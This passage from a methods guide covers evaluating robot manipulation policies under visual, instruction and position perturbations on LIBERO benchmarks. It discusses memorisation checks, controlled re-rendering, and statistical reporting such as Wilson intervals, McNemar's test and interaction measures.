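The derivation only works if the shared values are equally common in both sets, a condition the paper doesn't state. Suppose both sets contain the same two positions and two viewpoints, but position 1 and viewpoint 1 each appear in 90% of the first set's recordings and 10% of the second's. Then $C_{\text{overlap}}=4$ and the bound is zero, although the true value is 0.32. A few overlapping recordings may therefore leave much of the correlation in place.

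Xing and colleagues rendered each of LIBERO's 50 recordings per task from four random viewpoints, which gave 200 demonstrations per task in every condition. They split the tasks into two groups with different ranges of viewpoints, trained a policy on both groups, and tested it with the two groups' viewpoints swapped. Widening each range, or moving the two ranges closer together, took policies from complete failure to some success. This held for Diffusion Policy, MiniVLA and pi0, which had already been trained on a large amount of robot data. Because the number of demonstrations stayed the same, the improvement must come from how the viewpoints were distributed.

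The group also varied the number of bowl positions in each set from one to five. This comparison is less controlled because each position had 200 demonstrations, so the total number of demonstrations also grew fivefold. With more positions, the two policies that take instructions relied less on the shortcut, but Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions, did not.

On a real arm, the group recorded one object only from the left camera and another only from the right, with 20 demonstrations of each. With the cameras swapped, pi0 succeeded in 20% of trials and often went for the wrong object. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras raised success to 75%, though part of that gain may come from the additional data. Using an image model to generate each set's missing view instead raised success from 20% to 55%. Because the generated views added no new movements, they are better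 evidence that breaking the link between object and camera helps.

In a re-rendering study, the experimenter should assign settings to recordings independently of the task. She can render every task under every setting, or draw a random setting for each recording. If she rendered the drawer tasks in dim light and the bowl tasks in bright light, the policy would learn to associate dim light with drawer tasks.

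### Equal amounts of data and training

An altered training set is usually larger than the original, and the policy often trains on it for longer. To separate these effects from that of the variation, the experimenter needs a third policy, trained on unmodified re-renders. Let $S_{\text{orig}}$, $S_{\text{copy}}$ and $S_{\text{alt}}$ be the success rates of policies trained on the original recordings, on several unmodified copies of each, and on the same number of altered copies. Then

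$$S_{\text{alt}}-S_{\text{orig}}=\big[S_{\text{copy}}-S_{\text{orig}}\big]+\big[S_{\text{alt}}-S_{\text{copy}}\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of longer training and of the rendering process, and the second is the effect of the variation. If the altered images come from a generative model, the second bracket can be split further by training a fourth policy on true images, as Tu and colleagues did.

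"The same amount of training" can mean the same number of steps or the same number of passes through the data. LIBERO-Plus trains for 100,000 steps of 16 samples each, or 1.6 million samples. The OpenVLA team's filtered version of LIBERO has about 274,000 frames, so the same number of steps would go through it almost six times. If the altered demonstrations are about as long as the originals, 20,000 of them have some 3.2 million frames, and 1.6 million samples cover only half. Equal passes would therefore require about 12 times as many steps on the altered data. Equal steps are the better default, because every step changes the network. But a policy that sees the same frames six times may overfit, and adding unmodified copies doesn't prevent that. The original-data policy is therefore worth testing at several points during training, with its best result, chosen on separate validation scenes,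 as a second baseline.

The experimenter can also keep the dataset the same size by replacing the original recordings with altered ones. She renders each of 50 recordings once, under a randomly chosen setting, and compares training on these with training on 50 unmodified re-renders. Both sets have the same movements and number of frames, so the number of training steps and passes over the data also match. But the altered set contains few or no ordinary images, so a policy trained on it may do worse in the ordinary scene.

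### Holding out one factor entirely

Unmodified copies also serve as the baseline for a held-out factor $f$:

$$T_f=S_{\text{alt without }f}(f)-S_{\text{copy}}(f)$$

Here $S(f)$ is the success rate when factor $f$ changes in the test. A positive $T_f$ means that varying the other factors in training improved success when $f$ changes. Subtracting $S_{\text{copy}}(f)$ rather than $S_{\text{orig}}(f)$ avoids counting gains from longer training as transfer. Such gains may explain the apparent transfer to starting poses in LIBERO-Plus.

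She should repeat this with each factor in turn, because the result may depend on which factor is held out. In Wang's results, training on new table heights raised success under new lighting by 7 points and lowered it under camera changes by 9. With four factors, she needs six policies: four that each leave out one factor, one trained on all four, and one trained on unmodified copies. Training each policy three times takes 18 runs. If that is too many, the most useful factor to hold out is one that resembles the changes expected in use but is hard to render, such as the robot's starting pose.

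Factors that sound separate can also overlap. Moving a lamp changes the shadows on the tabletop, so a policy trained on new lighting has also been trained on some variation in the table's appearance. Tu and colleagues noticed that a generated camera view may contain a slightly different background. Before calling a factor held out, the experimenter should inspect the altered training images to confirm that it stays the same.

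## How to check whether the policy has memorised

The success rate alone may not show why a policy passes or fails a perturbation test. If the rate falls from 95% to 20% when the experimenter moves the bowl, the policy may have memorised where the bowl used to be, or it may locate bowls well only in the small patch of table that training covered. If the rate stays at 95% when the experimenter rewords the instruction, the policy may have coped with the new wording, or it may never have used the instruction at all.

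Five checks help to determine whether the policy has memorised its training data. The first two show what score recall alone would achieve, and the other three change the instruction, the target object and the target's position.

### Replaying a training trajectory blindly

The first check is to take a training recording of the task, execute its actions in every test scene without the policy or any camera input, and count the successes. If this blind replay succeeds in 70% of the scenes, a policy's 75% success rate is little evidence that it locates anything. The experimenter should also report the policy's success rate on only the scenes where replay fails, since those are the informative ones.

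*RESET* (2026), which builds robot programs from a single demonstration, uses blind replay as a baseline. Replay averaged 8% on the test layouts and the finished programs averaged 97%, so repeating one trajectory can't explain the result. Neither LIBERO-PRO nor LIBERO-Plus includes this baseline, although it would show how much of a 95% score on LIBERO's standard scenes could come from a memorised motion.

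A low replay score can also come from drift in the simulation. In *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, only 3,222 of 4,112 demonstrations (78%) succeeded when replayed from their own starting states in the same simulator build. Tasks with more contact did worse. The experimenter should therefore measure this success rate first and treat it as the maximum replay score. Restoring the complete simulator state may remove the problem. When *BiGym 2.0* (2026) did this for one demonstration, 20 replays were identical at every step.

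Replaying a demonstration sometimes works about as well as a learned policy. *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes putting the objects back roughly where they were in a demonstration and repeating its motor commands. One of the learned policies, after further improvement, beat replay at peeling, cutting and wiping, but tied with it at flipping. The comparison is rough because the policy and the replay were tested under different conditions. Still, the flipping score is no evidence that the policy needed its camera or touch sensors for that task.

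Repeating a recorded motion isn't always memorisation. The robot in *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation* (2023) first lines up its gripper with the object and then replays a demonstration. This method did better on everyday tasks than a policy network that started from the same alignment. Although the robot copies the motion, it uses the object's position, which the task depends on, to choose where to start.

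### Looking up the nearest training frame

At each decision, a lookup policy finds the training frame most similar to the current camera frame and executes the actions that followed it in the recording. It can react to what happens, but it can't produce a motion that isn't in the training data.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that Diffusion Policy works much like this when it has few demonstrations. They trained it to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each of 30 positions, and left a square in the middle of the table empty. To measure copying, they compared the policy's path $\tau$ with the closest training path $\tau_1$ and the second closest $\tau_2$:

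$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{s(\tau,\tau_1)}{s(\tau_1,\tau_2)}$$

Here $s$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. An exact copy scores 1, and a path halfway between the two training paths scores 0.5. The score doesn't measure whether the robot grasps the cup.

When the cup stood between training positions, the policy's path closely matched one of the four nearest training paths rather than a blend of them. With unfamiliar objects in view, the similarity between its path and a training path stayed close to 1, and the policy tended to follow one or two particular training paths. Even when a picture of a cat or a dog replaced the view from the fixed camera, the output closely resembled a training path.

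He et al. also built real lookup policies. With the cup at the training positions, a policy that compared raw pixels succeeded in 63.3% of trials. Another, which used a small trained network to compare images, succeeded in every trial, as did Diffusion Policy. These success rates don't show how well a lookup policy would work with the cup in a new position.

The comparison under visual changes is more useful for a re-rendering study. The group left the cup at a training position and made seven changes, such as extra objects, new shadows and unrelated images. The pixel lookup still chose the correct training path in six of the seven cases, and Diffusion Policy in five. A lookup can therefore keep the right motion under new lighting or clutter. Running one on the same altered scenes shows how much of a policy's robustness can't be explained by lookup alone.

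This evidence comes from one task with 30 demonstrations, and more data may change the behaviour. In a toy version, He and colleagues trained a large diffusion network on points from the outline of a star. With 20 points it reproduced those points, but with 100,000 it learned the outline.

### Blanking or scrambling the instruction

When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success rate on LIBERO's Object suite, where the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket, stayed largely unchanged. They conclude that the policy in practice maps images to actions and disregards language. Zhou and colleagues told the robot to put the salad dressing in the basket, then replaced that instruction with "xxx" or random letters. The robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. They illustrate this with a single task and give no counts.

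If training always pairs a scene with the same instruction, a policy can fit the demonstrations perfectly without using the instruction. Testing whether the policy uses it is therefore more informative in a scene that allows several tasks. *Harness VLA* (2026) describes LIBERO's Goal suite as varying the goal while keeping the scenes related. The suite's ten tasks share one arrangement of objects, so a policy that always did the same task would succeed about 10% of the time.

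It is therefore odd that Fei and colleagues report that blank instructions significantly reduced performance only on the Long suite. Something else in the input, such as small differences between starting states, may have revealed the task. Shuffling the instructions among the Goal tasks would help to test this, because a policy that relied on such a cue would still do the original task.

The results with reworded instructions suggest that the policies do use language on the Goal suite. A policy that ignored its instruction would lose nothing from a rewording, and seven of the ten policies had their lowest rewording score on Goal. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites succeeded in 98.5% of reworded Object tasks but only 47.6% of reworded Goal tasks, so it seems to depend on the words for Goal tasks but not for Object tasks.

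### Removing and replacing the target object

In LIBERO-PRO, the robot still reached for a target that Zhou and colleagues had removed. When they replaced the salad dressing with a similar-looking bottle that wasn't in the training data, the robot picked it up. But it also picked up a can of alphabet soup put in the same place, although the instruction still asked for salad dressing, so picking up the new bottle doesn't show that the policy had generalised to a new object.

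The removal test shows that a policy can reach without seeing the object, but not that it ignores the object when it is there. No action is correct once the object has gone, and the demonstrations never showed the arm staying still. Removing the object also makes the image unfamiliar, and the cup experiment showed that an unfamiliar image can make a policy fall back on a training path. This could happen even if the policy uses the object's position in ordinary scenes.

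Naming a different target that is already in the scene is better, because then a correct action exists. Fei and colleagues did this on the Object suite, changing the instruction and the success rule but not the scene. Success fell almost to zero. In one example, the instruction asked for butter and the robot put the alphabet soup in the basket, as it had in training. In nearly all the episodes they examined, the robot competently did the wrong task in this way, which is strong evidence that the instruction had little influence in those scenes.

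Zhou and colleagues also combined two tasks in one instruction. The policy could put the bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when asked to do both. They see this as more evidence that the policy memorised trajectories. But a policy that uses its camera and instruction properly could still fail if no demonstration had shown it how to continue after the first task.

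### Moving the target by measured distances

The last check moves the target in steps, starting with distances that training covered. Very small moves reveal little. A policy in *HINT-WAM* (2026) succeeded in 80.94% of 1,800 episodes with random object placements and in 78.88% with LIBERO's fixed test placements. The paper reports no sign that the policy had memorised the test placements, but this rules out only memorisation of those exact placements. A memorised motion would succeed about equally often on both sets if the random placements came from the same small starting areas.

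OpenVLA and pi0 failed in LIBERO-PRO when positions shifted by more than 0.2 units, and pi0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The table shows the lowest and highest average success rates among the four suites, in percent, for the benchmark's position test and its other changes.

| Change | OpenVLA | pi0 | pi0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99 | 82–98 | 93–98 |
| Object's appearance | 81–98 | 79–95 | 92–98 |
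| Instruction wording | 96–98 | 82–97 | 93–97 |
| Surroundings | 0–98 | 27–60 | 46–73 |
| Object's position | 0 | 0 | 8–38 |
| Different task | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |

A policy could score well when appearance and wording change by ignoring both, which is how Zhou and colleagues interpret these results. The results with new surroundings are harder to explain this way. With new surroundings, OpenVLA succeeded in 98% of Goal episodes but in none of the Object episodes. A policy that repeated its motion whatever the camera showed would have succeeded in both. The surroundings therefore affected OpenVLA's actions on the Object suite, either because the original ones cued a memorised motion or because the new ones disrupted its perception.

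The averages for moved objects also obscure large differences between tasks. The 38% that pi0.5 scored on the Goal suite is the average of four tasks with success rates of 88% to 98% and six with exactly zero. It put the bowl in the drawer in 94% of episodes but never put the bowl on the plate. Both tasks begin with grasping the bowl, so the policy may have grasped it in both and then missed the plate, or the bowl's new position may have been harder in the second task. Recording where the gripper first closes would help show which happened.

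Fei and colleagues similarly found that five policies, including pi0 and UniVLA, performed only slightly worse when extra objects appeared, but much worse when the target had a new position or orientation. They conclude that the policies rely on memorised positions.

### Memorised motion or a rule that extrapolates badly

Both groups describe their results as memorisation. The policy may instead have learned a rule that fits the demonstrations but extrapolates badly, because they never showed the object outside its usual place. One such rule is "go to the bowl, but never far from its usual place". A policy that follows this rule uses the bowl's position but still fails when the bowl moves 20 cm.

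These explanations predict different motions between the training positions. In an invented example, the training bowls are placed every 4 cm along a line from 0 to 20 cm, and the gripper must close within 2.5 cm of the bowl's centre. One policy copies the nearest training motion. The other follows the bowl correctly up to 20 cm, but beyond that moves only half as far as it should. The similarity score here uses only where the gripper closes.

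| Bowl at | Copying policy closes at | Other policy closes at | Who succeeds | Similarity, copying and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 8 cm | 8 cm | Both | 1 and 1 |
| 10 cm | 8 or 12 cm | 10 cm | Both | 1 and 0.5 |
| 30 cm | 20 cm | 25 cm | Neither | 1 and −0.25 |

The two policies have the same success rate at every position, so the experimenter can distinguish them only by where the gripper closes. The test positions must also be closer together than the training positions. If the experimenter tried only 0, 4 and 8 cm, the copying policy would seem to follow the bowl perfectly.

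For Diffusion Policy with 30 demonstrations, the cup experiment supports the view that the policy copies demonstrations, because each path matched a single demonstration even when the cup was between training positions. The evidence is much less clear for vision-language-action models on LIBERO. LIBERO-PRO reports success rates and shows nearly identical paths after the object moved, but a policy that had learned a rule that works only within the training area would also produce nearly identical paths if the object were far enough outside it. Distinguishing these explanations would require moving the bowl a centimetre or two within its original starting area and measuring whether the gripper moves with it.

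Swapping two objects is another useful test. If each was the target of some training task, the arm has already reached to both places, so a failure is less likely to come from an unfamiliar reach. The policy may still never have seen either object in its new place.

The experimenter can also retrain the policy with added demonstrations at new positions. If the policy copies, new successes should appear only near those positions, but if it has learned a better rule, they should also appear in the gaps between them, including gaps too wide for a copied motion to work.

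For the instruction, the two readings are compatible. A policy that recognises the scene and does the task that always went with it has memorised, in the sense that a cue identifying the scene drives its actions, but it has also learned a rule that fits every demonstration. The remaining disagreement is about what causes this behaviour and whether training on such data makes it unavoidable.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose reasoning model, on LIBERO's tasks by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. When they gave it an instruction for a different task in a familiar scene, it succeeded in 57.4% of episodes. Its training tasks paired scenes and instructions in the same way, which suggests that this pairing doesn't always prevent a policy from following new instructions.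 The model differs from pi0.5 in its size, its training method and its written reasoning before each move, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

### Policies of 2026 by type of change

*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) tests five policies on LIBERO-PRO, including the paper's own, which produces a set of internal numerical "thoughts" before it predicts its actions. The table averages these results over the four suites and adds the two policies that Tang and colleagues compare. All figures are success rates in percent.

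| Policy | Appearance | Wording | Position | Different task | Mean | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 27.6 | 59.0 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 23.3 | Wu and colleagues |
| X-VLA | 78.4 | 82.9 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 44.8 | Wu and colleagues |
| VLA-Adapter | 73.8 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 19.8 | 46.1 | Wu and colleagues |
| pi0.5 | 86.0 | 94.5 | 26.8 | 24.8 | 58.0 | Wu and colleagues |
| Continuous Reasoning | 84.6 | **94.9** | 39.3 | 37.1 | **64.0** | Wu and colleagues |
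| pi0.5, first LIBERO-PRO results | **96.0** | 95.8 | 20.8 | 0.75 | 53.3 | Tang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B after reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 73.3 | **57.5** | **57.4** | 62.1 | Tang and colleagues |

pi0.5 has the highest wording score in the table, 95.8% in its first LIBERO-PRO results, but Continuous Reasoning is within one percentage point of it.

 The means are much less informative. Suppose a policy repeats its original motion whatever changes, and succeeds $S_0$ of the time in unaltered scenes. It would still succeed about that often after changes of appearance and wording, and never after the other two, so its mean would be

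$$\frac{S_0+S_0+0+0}{4}=\frac{S_0}{2}$$

With $S_0=97\%$, the mean is 48.5%, slightly more than X-VLA or VLA-Adapter scored. A policy that used all its inputs but was clumsy, and so succeeded half the time under every change, would have almost the same mean. Wu and colleagues make a similar point when they call changes of appearance and wording "spuriously forgiving" for policies that replay nearly the same actions.

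Continuous Reasoning and the trained Qwen model have similar means, at 64.0% and 62.1%, but Continuous Reasoning does better by more than 20 points when the original motion is still right, while the Qwen model does better by about 20 points when the motion has to change. On unaltered LIBERO, the Qwen model succeeds 74.4% of the time, compared with 96.9% for pi0.5. The Qwen model's errors are spread across all the conditions, which suggests it has trouble carrying out tasks in general more than with any one input.

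The two rows for pi0.5 differ most in their scores on different tasks, at 24.8% and 0.75%. Tang and colleagues took pi0.5's scores from the first version of LIBERO-PRO rather than running the policy themselves, whereas Wu and colleagues refer to the benchmark's current protocol. The tasks or the tested copy of pi0.5 may have changed in between. Against the higher figure, the Qwen model's lead on different tasks would shrink from about 57 points to 33. Running both policies on the same version, and counting how often each completes the original task instead of the new one, would show how much of that lead comes from following the instruction.

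## How to compute and report the result

Many policy comparisons use a few dozen trials or a single training run. Before interpreting a drop in success, the experimenter needs to know how much the score could have changed by chance.

### The interval around a success rate

If a policy succeeds in $k$ of $n$ independent trials, its measured success rate is $\hat p=k/n$, and an approximate 95% interval is

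$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 30 successes in 50 trials, this gives 60%, give or take 14 percentage points.

The formula fails at the extremes. For 10 successes in 10 trials it gives an interval of zero width, as if the policy could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

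For 30 successes in 50 trials, the confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 46% to 72%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the interval for every possible result of ten trials. Seven successes are compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%, and ten successes with a true rate as low as 72%.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), about 100 trials are enough to measure a single success rate to within ten percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy, according to another survey, *Physical AI* (2026).

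The experimenter should fix the number of trials in advance. If she checks after every trial and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, she will get false alarms more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), allow early stopping without this problem.

### Absolute and relative drops

Let $S_0$ be the success rate without the change and $S_1$ the rate with it. The absolute drop is the closed-loop gap $G_B$ under another name, and the relative drop divides it by $S_0$:

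$$D_{\text{abs}}=S_0-S_1,\qquad D_{\text{rel}}=\frac{S_0-S_1}{S_0}$$

They can rank two policies in opposite orders when the policies start from different scores, as in the camera results of Fei and colleagues:

| Policy | Unchanged | Moved camera | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 75.4 points | 98.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 78.5 points | 82.4% |

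OpenVLA has the smaller absolute drop only because it started with a lower success rate. The relative drop corrects for this, but it is unreliable when $S_0$ is low. A policy that goes from 5 successes in 50 trials to 4 has a relative drop of 20%, even though the difference is a single success. Reporting $S_0$ and $S_1$ lets readers compute either measure. Someone choosing a policy for a room where the camera will move mainly needs $S_1$.

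Writing "percent" for percentage points also causes confusion. The abstract of *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* reports a rise from 60.7% to 80.6% as "+19.9%". That is a gain of 19.9 percentage points, or 33% in relative terms.

### Success as a function of severity

If the experimenter tested several severities, she should report the success rate $S(v)$ at each severity $v$, with its interval. In this invented example, she turns the camera by four different angles:

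| Policy | 0° | 5° | 10° | 20° | 40° | Mean of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | 92% | 60% | 20% | 66.5% |
| B | 95% | 80% | 72% | 64% | 50% | 66.5% |

The means are equal, but A is better if the camera might slip by a few degrees, and B is better if someone might remount it badly. Averaging over the angle instead of over the four settings favours B, because half of the range lies between 20° and 40°. The area under each curve, divided by 40°, is about 62% for A and 66% for B. A single summary number therefore depends on how the settings are spaced as well as on the policy.

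### Paired comparisons

Two policies tested on different scenes may score differently because one got easier scenes. It is better to run both on the same scenes, with the same perturbation and random seeds, and count the scenes where only one succeeds.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, trained policies to predict features of future camera frames instead of generating whole future images. They compared two such policies with baselines of the same architecture, one built on the image generator Ovis-U1 and the other on the video generator Wan. Every policy attempted the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus variants once. The published rates imply that 240 of these were camera variants, which gives the following counts:

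| Architecture | Both succeed | Only the new policy | Only the baseline | Neither | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 130 | 71 | 9 | 30 | +25.8 ± 6.5 points |
| Wan | 30 | 31 | 28 | 151 | +1.3 ± 6.3 points |

Let $b$ be the number of scenes that only the new policy solved, $c$ the number that only the baseline solved, and $n$ the total. The difference is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

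$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

McNemar's test uses only $b$ and $c$. If the policies were equally good, each of these scenes would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact form of the test, as given in *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), is

$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

For 71 and 9, $p$ is about $4\times10^{-13}$, so chance can't explain the difference. For 31 and 28, $p$ is 0.79, which is no evidence of a difference. The two policies could still differ, because the interval runs from 5 points worse to 7.5 points better.

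One clear result and one unclear result don't by themselves prove that the new training helped one architecture more than the other. That needs its own test. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, compares the logarithms of the two ratios:

$$z=\frac{\ln(b_1/c_1)-\ln(b_2/c_2)}{\sqrt{1/b_1+1/c_1+1/b_2+1/c_2}}$$

For the camera counts, $z$ is about 4.5, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The formula assumes two independent sets of scenes, but Yu and colleagues used one set for both. Resampling the scenes, while keeping all four policies' results for each scene together, would avoid that assumption.

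Testing many factors also produces false alarms. Ten policies and seven kinds of change give 70 comparisons, and three or four would fall below $p=0.05$ even if nothing differed. *MOSAIC-VLA* (2026) therefore chose 1,120 LIBERO-Plus variants and one main comparison before running the evaluation.

### Episodes, scenes and training runs

A score can change because the same policy acts differently on a second attempt, because the experimenter picked other scenes, or because she trained the policy again. If she trains $M$ copies and runs each $K$ times in the same $N$ scenes, the variance of the average score is roughly

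$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scene}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{MNK}$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from one source. Suppose these are 5, 30 and 38 points, with 3 training runs, 40 scenes and 10 episodes in each. The standard error is then 5.7 points. Running 100 episodes per scene would lower it only to 5.6, because extra episodes don't add scenes or training runs.

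Policies that generate actions from random noise can score differently in identical scenes. In 2026, *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* repeated one evaluation ten times with fixed scenes and varying noise, and found that the average success rate swung by 8 to 10 points. With more runs, the swings shrank to 2 or 3 points. Fixing the noise seed makes a result repeatable, but another seed might give a different score, so it is better to use several seeds.

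Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. For the 168,000 episodes at the third severity level of *LIBERO-RIG*, the interval is 76.5% to 76.9% if episodes are treated as independent, but 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide, if the task is the unit. To get the wider interval, *LIBERO-RIG* draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the episodes of each drawn task together, and recomputes the average. It repeats this 5,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The paper warns that this method may be inaccurate with only ten tasks per suite.

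The right unit to resample depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only LIBERO's existing tasks, the experimenter can treat the tasks as fixed and resample starting scenes. If it concerns unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of trials.

Repeats cause the same problem in paired tests. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran three pairs of trials for each scene seed. McNemar's test would have treated the three pairs as independent scenes and could have given too small a $p$-value, so the study relied on resampling whole seeds.

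An interval computed from one trained policy doesn't include the variation between training runs. In *HIVE-Bench* (2026), three training runs with the image encoder DINOv2 scored 28.2%, 29.1% and 32.3%, while three with another encoder scored within half a point of each other. Yu and colleagues trained each of their selected policies three times, and the standard deviations on LIBERO-Plus were only 0.4 points.

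Part of the spread between training runs is noise from the trials. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), three policies for picking up a cylinder scored 85%, 82.5% and 92.5% over 40 trials each. Their standard deviation is 5.2 points, and trial noise alone would produce about 5.4, so these scores are no evidence that the training seed mattered. The four SmolVLA copies mentioned earlier, some of which rarely got the arm moving, differed more clearly. According to *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a spread that wide would be very unlikely if all four shared one failure rate ($p=0.001$). Once the arm had started, their success rates didn't differ detectably.

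To compare two training methods, the experimenter can train both with each seed, subtract the scores within each seed, and average the differences. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) does this with three seeds, and doesn't count the episodes or the seven LIBERO-Plus factors as extra training runs. If the three differences have standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% interval is their mean plus or minus $2.5s$, so an effect has to be fairly large or very consistent to be established with three seeds.

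### When two changes occur together

Suppose a policy succeeds in 97% of unaltered scenes, 60% with a moved camera and 77% with image noise. Write these rates as $s_{00}=0.97$, $s_{10}=0.60$ and $s_{01}=0.77$, and let $s_{11}$ be the rate with both changes. There are two simple predictions:

$$\text{effects multiply:}\;\; s_{11}=\frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}=0.476\qquad\quad \text{drops add:}\;\; s_{11}=s_{10}+s_{01}-s_{00}=0.40$$

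An "interaction" is a departure from whichever prediction the experimenter chose, so she has to say which one she used.

Fei and colleagues use multiplication. Their compositionality gap is a covariance calculated only over successful trials. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be 1 when the first or second change is present and 0 otherwise, and let $Y=1$ mean success. With equal numbers of trials in the four conditions, the share of successes that come from condition $ab$ is $p_{ab}=s_{ab}/\Sigma$, where $\Sigma=s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11}$. The gap is then

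$$\Delta=\operatorname{Cov}(D_1,D_2\mid Y=1)=p_{11}-(p_{10}+p_{11})(p_{01}+p_{11})$$

Because the four shares sum to 1, this simplifies to

$$\Delta=p_{11}p_{00}-p_{10}p_{01}=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{\Sigma^2}$$

The numerator is zero exactly when the effects multiply. If the drops add, $\Sigma=2.74$ and

$$\Delta=\frac{0.40\times0.97-0.60\times0.77}{2.74^2}\approx-0.01$$

The gap stays small even in extreme cases. If the policy never succeeded with both changes, it would be only −0.08.

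Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with six single changes and all 15 pairs, running 2,000 trials for each. All 15 gaps were negative, and 12 had $p<0.05$ in a chi-square test. That test uses only the successes. Counting the failures too would bring the other three below 0.05, provided the trials are independent. For this policy, two changes together generally did more harm than multiplication predicts.

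The paper also attributes the gaps to entangled features inside the model. Success rates can't establish that, because a gap can be negative even if combining the changes makes no scene harder. Suppose a policy solves 97 of 100 scenes. Moving the camera makes it fail in 37 of those, and noise makes it fail in 20 others. With both changes it fails in all 57 and solves 40, so the combined drop equals the sum of the separate drops, and the gap is −0.01. In eight of the 15 pairs, success was higher than adding the drops would predict, so failures in largely separate scenes could explain those gaps.

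That explanation doesn't work for every pair. With a new background and a moved camera, adding the drops from each change alone predicts 46% success, but the policy's success rate was only 37.7%. If the single and combined tests used the same scenes and settings, the policy must have failed in some scenes that it could solve under either change alone.

Results for individual scenes would settle the question. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) applies six changes separately and then all together, in matched scenes. Let $p_{\text{indep}}$ be the product of the single success rates, $p_{\text{conj}}$ the share of scenes solved under every single change, and $p_{\text{sim}}$ the success rate with all the changes at once. Then

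$$p_{\text{sim}}-p_{\text{indep}}=\big[p_{\text{conj}}-p_{\text{indep}}\big]+\big[p_{\text{sim}}-p_{\text{conj}}\big]$$

The first bracket depends on whether the changes cause failures in the same scenes, and the second is the effect of combining them. In the example with 100 scenes, the second bracket is zero. If the policy acts partly at random, each scene needs several runs, or a chance failure in a single run will look like sensitivity to a change.

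*LIBERO-Pro2.0* subtracts the lowest success rate under any single perturbation from the success rate under the combined perturbations. In the running example, this gives $0.476-0.60=-0.12$ even when the effects multiply exactly. The paper notes that a negative value doesn't establish an interaction.

### What an audit of the raw results can reveal

In RoboSeed, Ma and colleagues tested ABot-M0 on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, with one episode each. Their raw output contained duplicate results for 101 tasks, and for three of these, one result was a success and the other a failure. They kept the most recent result for each task, which gave 8,027 successes, or 80.03%. Counting all three conflicts as failures would give 80.01%, and counting them all as successes would give 80.04%. Publishing the rule, the alternatives and these bounds lets readers see that the choice of rule hardly affected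 the score.

Running one episode per variant covers many variants but doesn't measure how often the same variant would succeed if run again. Only three of the 101 duplicate pairs had different outcomes, whereas about 32 would be expected to differ if each run had an independent 80% chance of success. Success may therefore depend mostly on the variant rather than chance, although the duplicates may not have been independent or typical runs.

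The averaging method changed the result more than the conflicts did. Counting every variant equally gives 80.0%, while averaging the seven category scores gives 81.2%, because the camera and starting-pose categories, which are hard, have more variants than lighting and background.

Ma and colleagues count 2,402 variants in the Spatial suite, while the original paper by Fei and colleagues lists 2,293, although both give a total of 10,030. The sample sizes in Yu and colleagues fit the count of 2,402, so the released benchmark may divide its tasks among the suites differently from the published table. Anyone comparing suite scores should therefore report the denominators.

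### Reporting checklist

- **Versions:** the policy checkpoint, simulator, benchmark release and evaluation code, with any corrections to them.
- **Changes:** the physical settings of each perturbation factor, fixed before the test, and the result of the unmodified re-render.
- **Exclusions:** every scene or demonstration dropped, including failed replays, with the reason and the number per condition.
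- **Counts:** successes and trials for every factor, severity and suite, and the rule for crashes, reruns and duplicates.
- **Drops:** success with and without the change, and drops labelled as points or percent.
- **Pairing:** which scenes and random seeds the policies shared, and how many scenes only one of them solved.
- **Uncertainty:** a 95% interval, the unit it treats as independent, and the number of training runs.
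- **Comparisons:** the main comparison and stopping rule chosen in advance, and how many other comparisons the study made.
- **Combined changes:** whether the prediction multiplies effects or adds drops, with all four success rates.
- **Raw results:** one row per episode, with the task, scene, settings, seeds and outcome.
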